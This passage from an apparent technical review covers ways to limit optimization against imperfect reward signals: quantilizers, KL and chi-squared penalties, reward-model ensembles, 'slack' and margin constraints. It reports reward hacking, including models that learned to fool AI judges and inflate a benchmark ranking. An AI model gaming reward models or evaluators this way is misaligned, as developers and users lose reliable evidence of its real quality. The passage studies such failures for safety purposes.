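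The guarantee also requires a safe base distribution. If a model trained to imitate people gives a harmful action a probability of $10^{-4}$, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ may take that action 1% of the time, even if real people would almost never do so. But a very accurate imitator may put nearly all its probability on what a person would do, leaving the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where trusted distributions would come from, and nobody has a general answer.

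Even real human behaviour can be a poor base if ordinary actions often do great good or great harm. Carey's analysis makes this weakness precise. Let $U$ be the proxy score and $I$ the value it leaves out. If $I$ is never more than $c$ and averages at least $-k$ under the base distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[U + I] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_Q[U] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{(1-q)\,c}{q}.$$

With $q = 0.01$, $k = 0.01$ and $c = 0$, true value falls short of the score by at most 1. With $c = 1$, the shortfall can reach 100. This happens when 99% of the base distribution has an unscored benefit of 1, which offsets a loss of 100 in the remaining 1%, and the quantilizer picks only from that 1%. Carey shows that if the unscored value has no upper limit, a quantilizer with $q$ below 1 has no guarantee, while plain imitation still has one.

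### Penalties for moving away from the original model

Developers of language models more often use a softer limit. They let training change every answer's probability but subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With reward $r$ and penalty weight $\beta$, the best trained model is

$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the original. If the original model's rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, this formula gives an average reward gain of $\sigma\sqrt{2 \times \text{KL}}$, so doubling the gain requires four times the KL divergence. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows how to use only the original model's answers to estimate the best possible gain at each level of KL divergence. A developer can use this estimate to set a limit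 on KL divergence before training. However, the estimate covers only measured reward, so it can't be used to find where true quality starts to fall.

Recent experiments on KL penalties give mixed results. *iADD* (2026) found that a KL penalty reduced exploitation of the reward in image generators, but the resulting model performed worse than one trained by the paper's own method without the penalty. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained language models against AI judges and omitted the KL penalty by default because they had not seen it improve performance. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) explains that, near the end of training with a KL penalty, further protection that makes bad outputs rarer should be expected to lower the average return.

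*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that penalizing steep slopes in the training landscape worked better than a KL penalty on a range of tasks. The paper argues that reward models are more accurate where the landscape is flat. The method resembles sharpness-aware minimization, but here flatness protects against errors in the reward rather than changes to the weights.

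KL penalties fail because they charge so little for making a very rare answer much more common. In the heavy-tailed example from Kwa and colleagues' theory, raising an answer's probability from one in a billion to 1% gave a KL divergence of only about 0.15. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add a penalty based on the *chi-squared divergence*,

$$D_{\chi^2} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \frac{\left(\pi(a) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\right)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)},$$

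which is about 50,000 for the same change.

Limiting chi-squared divergence also limits how unreliable the reward model can become during training. If the reward model's root-mean-square error on the original model's answers is $\varepsilon$, its average error on the trained model's answers is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{1 + 2D_{\chi^2}}$, where $D_{\chi^2}$ is the divergence. At a divergence of 4, the average error is at most $3\varepsilon$. KL divergence gives no comparable limit, because chi-squared divergence can be very large even when KL divergence is tiny.

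In an example adapted from Huang and colleagues, a model gives a decent answer, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare answers each have a probability of 0.05%, and one is worth 1 while the other is worth 0. All other answers are worth 0. Neither rare answer appears in the training data, and the reward model swaps their scores, giving the worthless one a 1.

With $\beta = 0.05$, a model trained with a KL penalty gives the worthless rare answer 96% of the time, and the average true value of its answers is 0.02. With Huang and colleagues' combined penalty, the model gives that answer 0.5% of the time, and the average is 0.497. The KL penalty gives an average of 0.470 at its best setting, $\beta \approx 0.145$, but the developer would need to know the true values to find that setting, and doesn't.

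The chi-squared penalty also holds back rare answers that are excellent. If the reward model had scored the two rare answers correctly, the KL penalty with $\beta = 0.05$ would have produced an average of about 0.98, while the combined penalty would still have produced about 0.50. Huang and colleagues prove that their method can compete with any policy the data cover well, if people's choices follow a standard statistical model and the trained model can represent the right solution. They acknowledge that nobody knows how to choose the best $\beta$ from the data. The penalty can also be hard to compute because the probability ratios may be huge. *RSPO* (2025) had to cap the size of each update to keep training stable, which may weaken the penalty where the ratios are most extreme.

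### Pessimism across several reward models

Developers can also train several reward models and trust a score less when the models disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) calls this principle *pessimism*, meaning that training should use a lower reward where the reward is uncertain. Suppose three models all give one answer a score of 0.7, and give another answer 1.0, 1.0 and 0.3. The second answer has the higher average, 0.77, but a developer who uses the lowest score will prefer the first. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies this lowest-score rule to models that learn directly from people's choices.

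*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which conservative ways of combining scores from several models substantially reduced overoptimization, particularly when the human labels were noisy. These methods require computing time for the extra models and lose good answers on which the models disagree.

Pessimism fails when the reward models share an error, because they then agree. If each of $K$ models has an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

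$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right).$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, three models reduce the variance by a third, but no number of models can reduce it by more than half. Taking the lowest score doesn't help if every model has learned to reward length. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* therefore studies which part of the error remains after a developer combines the scores, and how a search for high-scoring answers exploits it. It also cites work by Gleave and Irving in which choosing new training examples by how much the models disagreed was no better than choosing at random, so disagreement may be a poor guide to where reward models are wrong.

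*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that caution at one stage of training can do harm at the next. The researchers trained three copies of a 14-billion-parameter model with different penalties for departing from the original model, then trained each copy further against a group of reward models. The cumulative gap between the reward and true performance on mathematics problems was 31 for the least cautious copy, 43 for the middle one and 146 for the most cautious.

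This is weak evidence, because three results would come out in increasing order by chance one time in six, and each copy also had a different penalty in the second stage. Sahoo and colleagues think cautious training narrowed the model's answers, but the three copies had nearly identical entropy before the second stage, and the most cautious copy's entropy then rose slightly. The experiment doesn't establish that narrowing caused the result, though the concern is reasonable because a model with less variety has fewer alternatives to learn from.

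### Broader targets and the problem of drift

All of these methods restrain a system that is still trying to get a high score. *Aligned AI Needs Slack*, a forum post its writer calls "half-baked", proposes changing the target instead. It argues that an AI should be indifferent among a wide range of outcomes, so that it has many acceptable options and no reason to deceive people to reach a single best one.

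Readers of the post suggested two ways to keep slack in AI systems. Designers could set coarser targets, such as a room temperature between 18 and 22 degrees instead of exactly 20, so that the AI would put less effort into precision and resist correction less. Or the AI could pursue several human preferences at once and make only changes that improve some without worsening others. The second proposal can block useful changes when resources are limited, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's budget example.

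An AI with a utility function can still have slack, contrary to the post's claim, because the function can give every outcome in a range the same value. But a wide range doesn't guarantee restraint or make good outcomes likely. For example, an AI that has to make at least 100 components may keep acquiring machines to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. One commenter pointed out that if an AI values every outcome equally, its behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

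A related objection is that slack lets behaviour drift. Most changes to a good design make it worse, so an uncorrected system tends to deteriorate. With the smooth score $100 - 2x^2$, deliberately staying 0.1 away from the optimum lowers the score by 0.02 points, however long the system stays there. If each update instead moves the system by 0.1 in a random direction, the expected loss rises from 0.02 after one update to 2 after 100, because the average squared distance from the optimum keeps growing.

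The objection is a good one against leaving behaviour unspecified, but it doesn't apply to spare capacity that designers choose and maintain. A thermostat can allow a range of temperatures and still act when the room reaches the edge of that range. A quantilizer also avoids the tie-breaking problem, because its base distribution determines how it chooses among acceptable actions. MIRI adds that this distribution may also keep the quantilizer from handing its task to a maximizer, if it gives that action a low enough probability.

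### How slack gets spent

Whatever method designers choose, developers still tune settings, compare versions, and release the one that looks best. Each of these steps is another round of optimization and can remove slack that the training process kept.

*Embedded Agency* warns that a quantilizer gives its operators a setting that appears to improve performance while increasing the risk of failure, which may be sudden. In the table of quantilizers, every reduction in $q$ raises the score, so a team that looks only at scores will keep reducing $q$. Testing may not stop them, because even when the chance of a disaster has reached $10^{-3}$ per use, 1,000 trials have a 37% chance of showing none.

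Selecting among models can have the same effect as lowering $q$. Suppose 20 quantilizers with $q = 0.01$ each propose a plan, and the developer uses the one with the highest score. Each quantilizer can make a harmful plan at most 100 times as likely as it was under the base distribution, but the selection can make it up to 2,000 times as likely. The developer has in effect reduced $q$ to 0.0005, although every system still has the setting that the safety team approved.

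Choosing models by a public benchmark can also favour the ones that exploit it. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, some models trained against reasoning judges learned to write answers that fooled both those judges and stronger ones. One 8-billion-parameter model won about 90% of comparisons in a creative writing benchmark this way and ranked above several leading models of the time.

Competition also pushes companies to cut slack. Customers can compare prices and benchmark scores but can seldom see margins, so a company that keeps slack may look worse than a rival that has used it up. This is an argument about incentives, and it doesn't show how much slack companies actually give up. People can also reduce a margin because it would block a project, as officials did when they relaxed the X-29's specification.

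Designers can protect slack better by making it a constraint than by adding it to the objective. If the objective is the score plus 0.5 times the margin, the optimizer will give up a unit of margin for any gain of more than 0.5 points. A rule that the margin must be at least 10 stops the optimizer from going below 10, however much the score would improve. The rule may sacrifice performance if the required margin is larger than necessary, so someone needs the authority to change it. That person's own results should not improve when the margin shrinks.

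An optimizer will often push the system up to the constraint, so errors in measuring the margin matter. Suppose a design has a true margin of 9, the minimum is 10, and each test has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The design passes a single test 16% of the time. But if a team tests 20 equally poor versions, at least one will pass 97% of the time. Retesting the version that passed on fresh cases would catch the mistake 84% of the time.

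Those fresh cases have to come from outside the training score. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing. When they used only a reward model, the reward model's score kept rising but results on external benchmarks eventually declined, so a team without those benchmarks would have kept training.

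The developers then had a language model periodically read the answers produced in training and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. This let them train the model for longer and improved its results on the external benchmarks. It also suppressed the habits in the trained model's reasoning, which the reward model did not score directly. But every new penalty becomes part of the objective, so a low rate of the penalized habits is no longer independent evidence of quality. The developers still need tests that neither the reward model nor the penalty writer has influenced, and have to replace those tests once they start using the results to choose between models.
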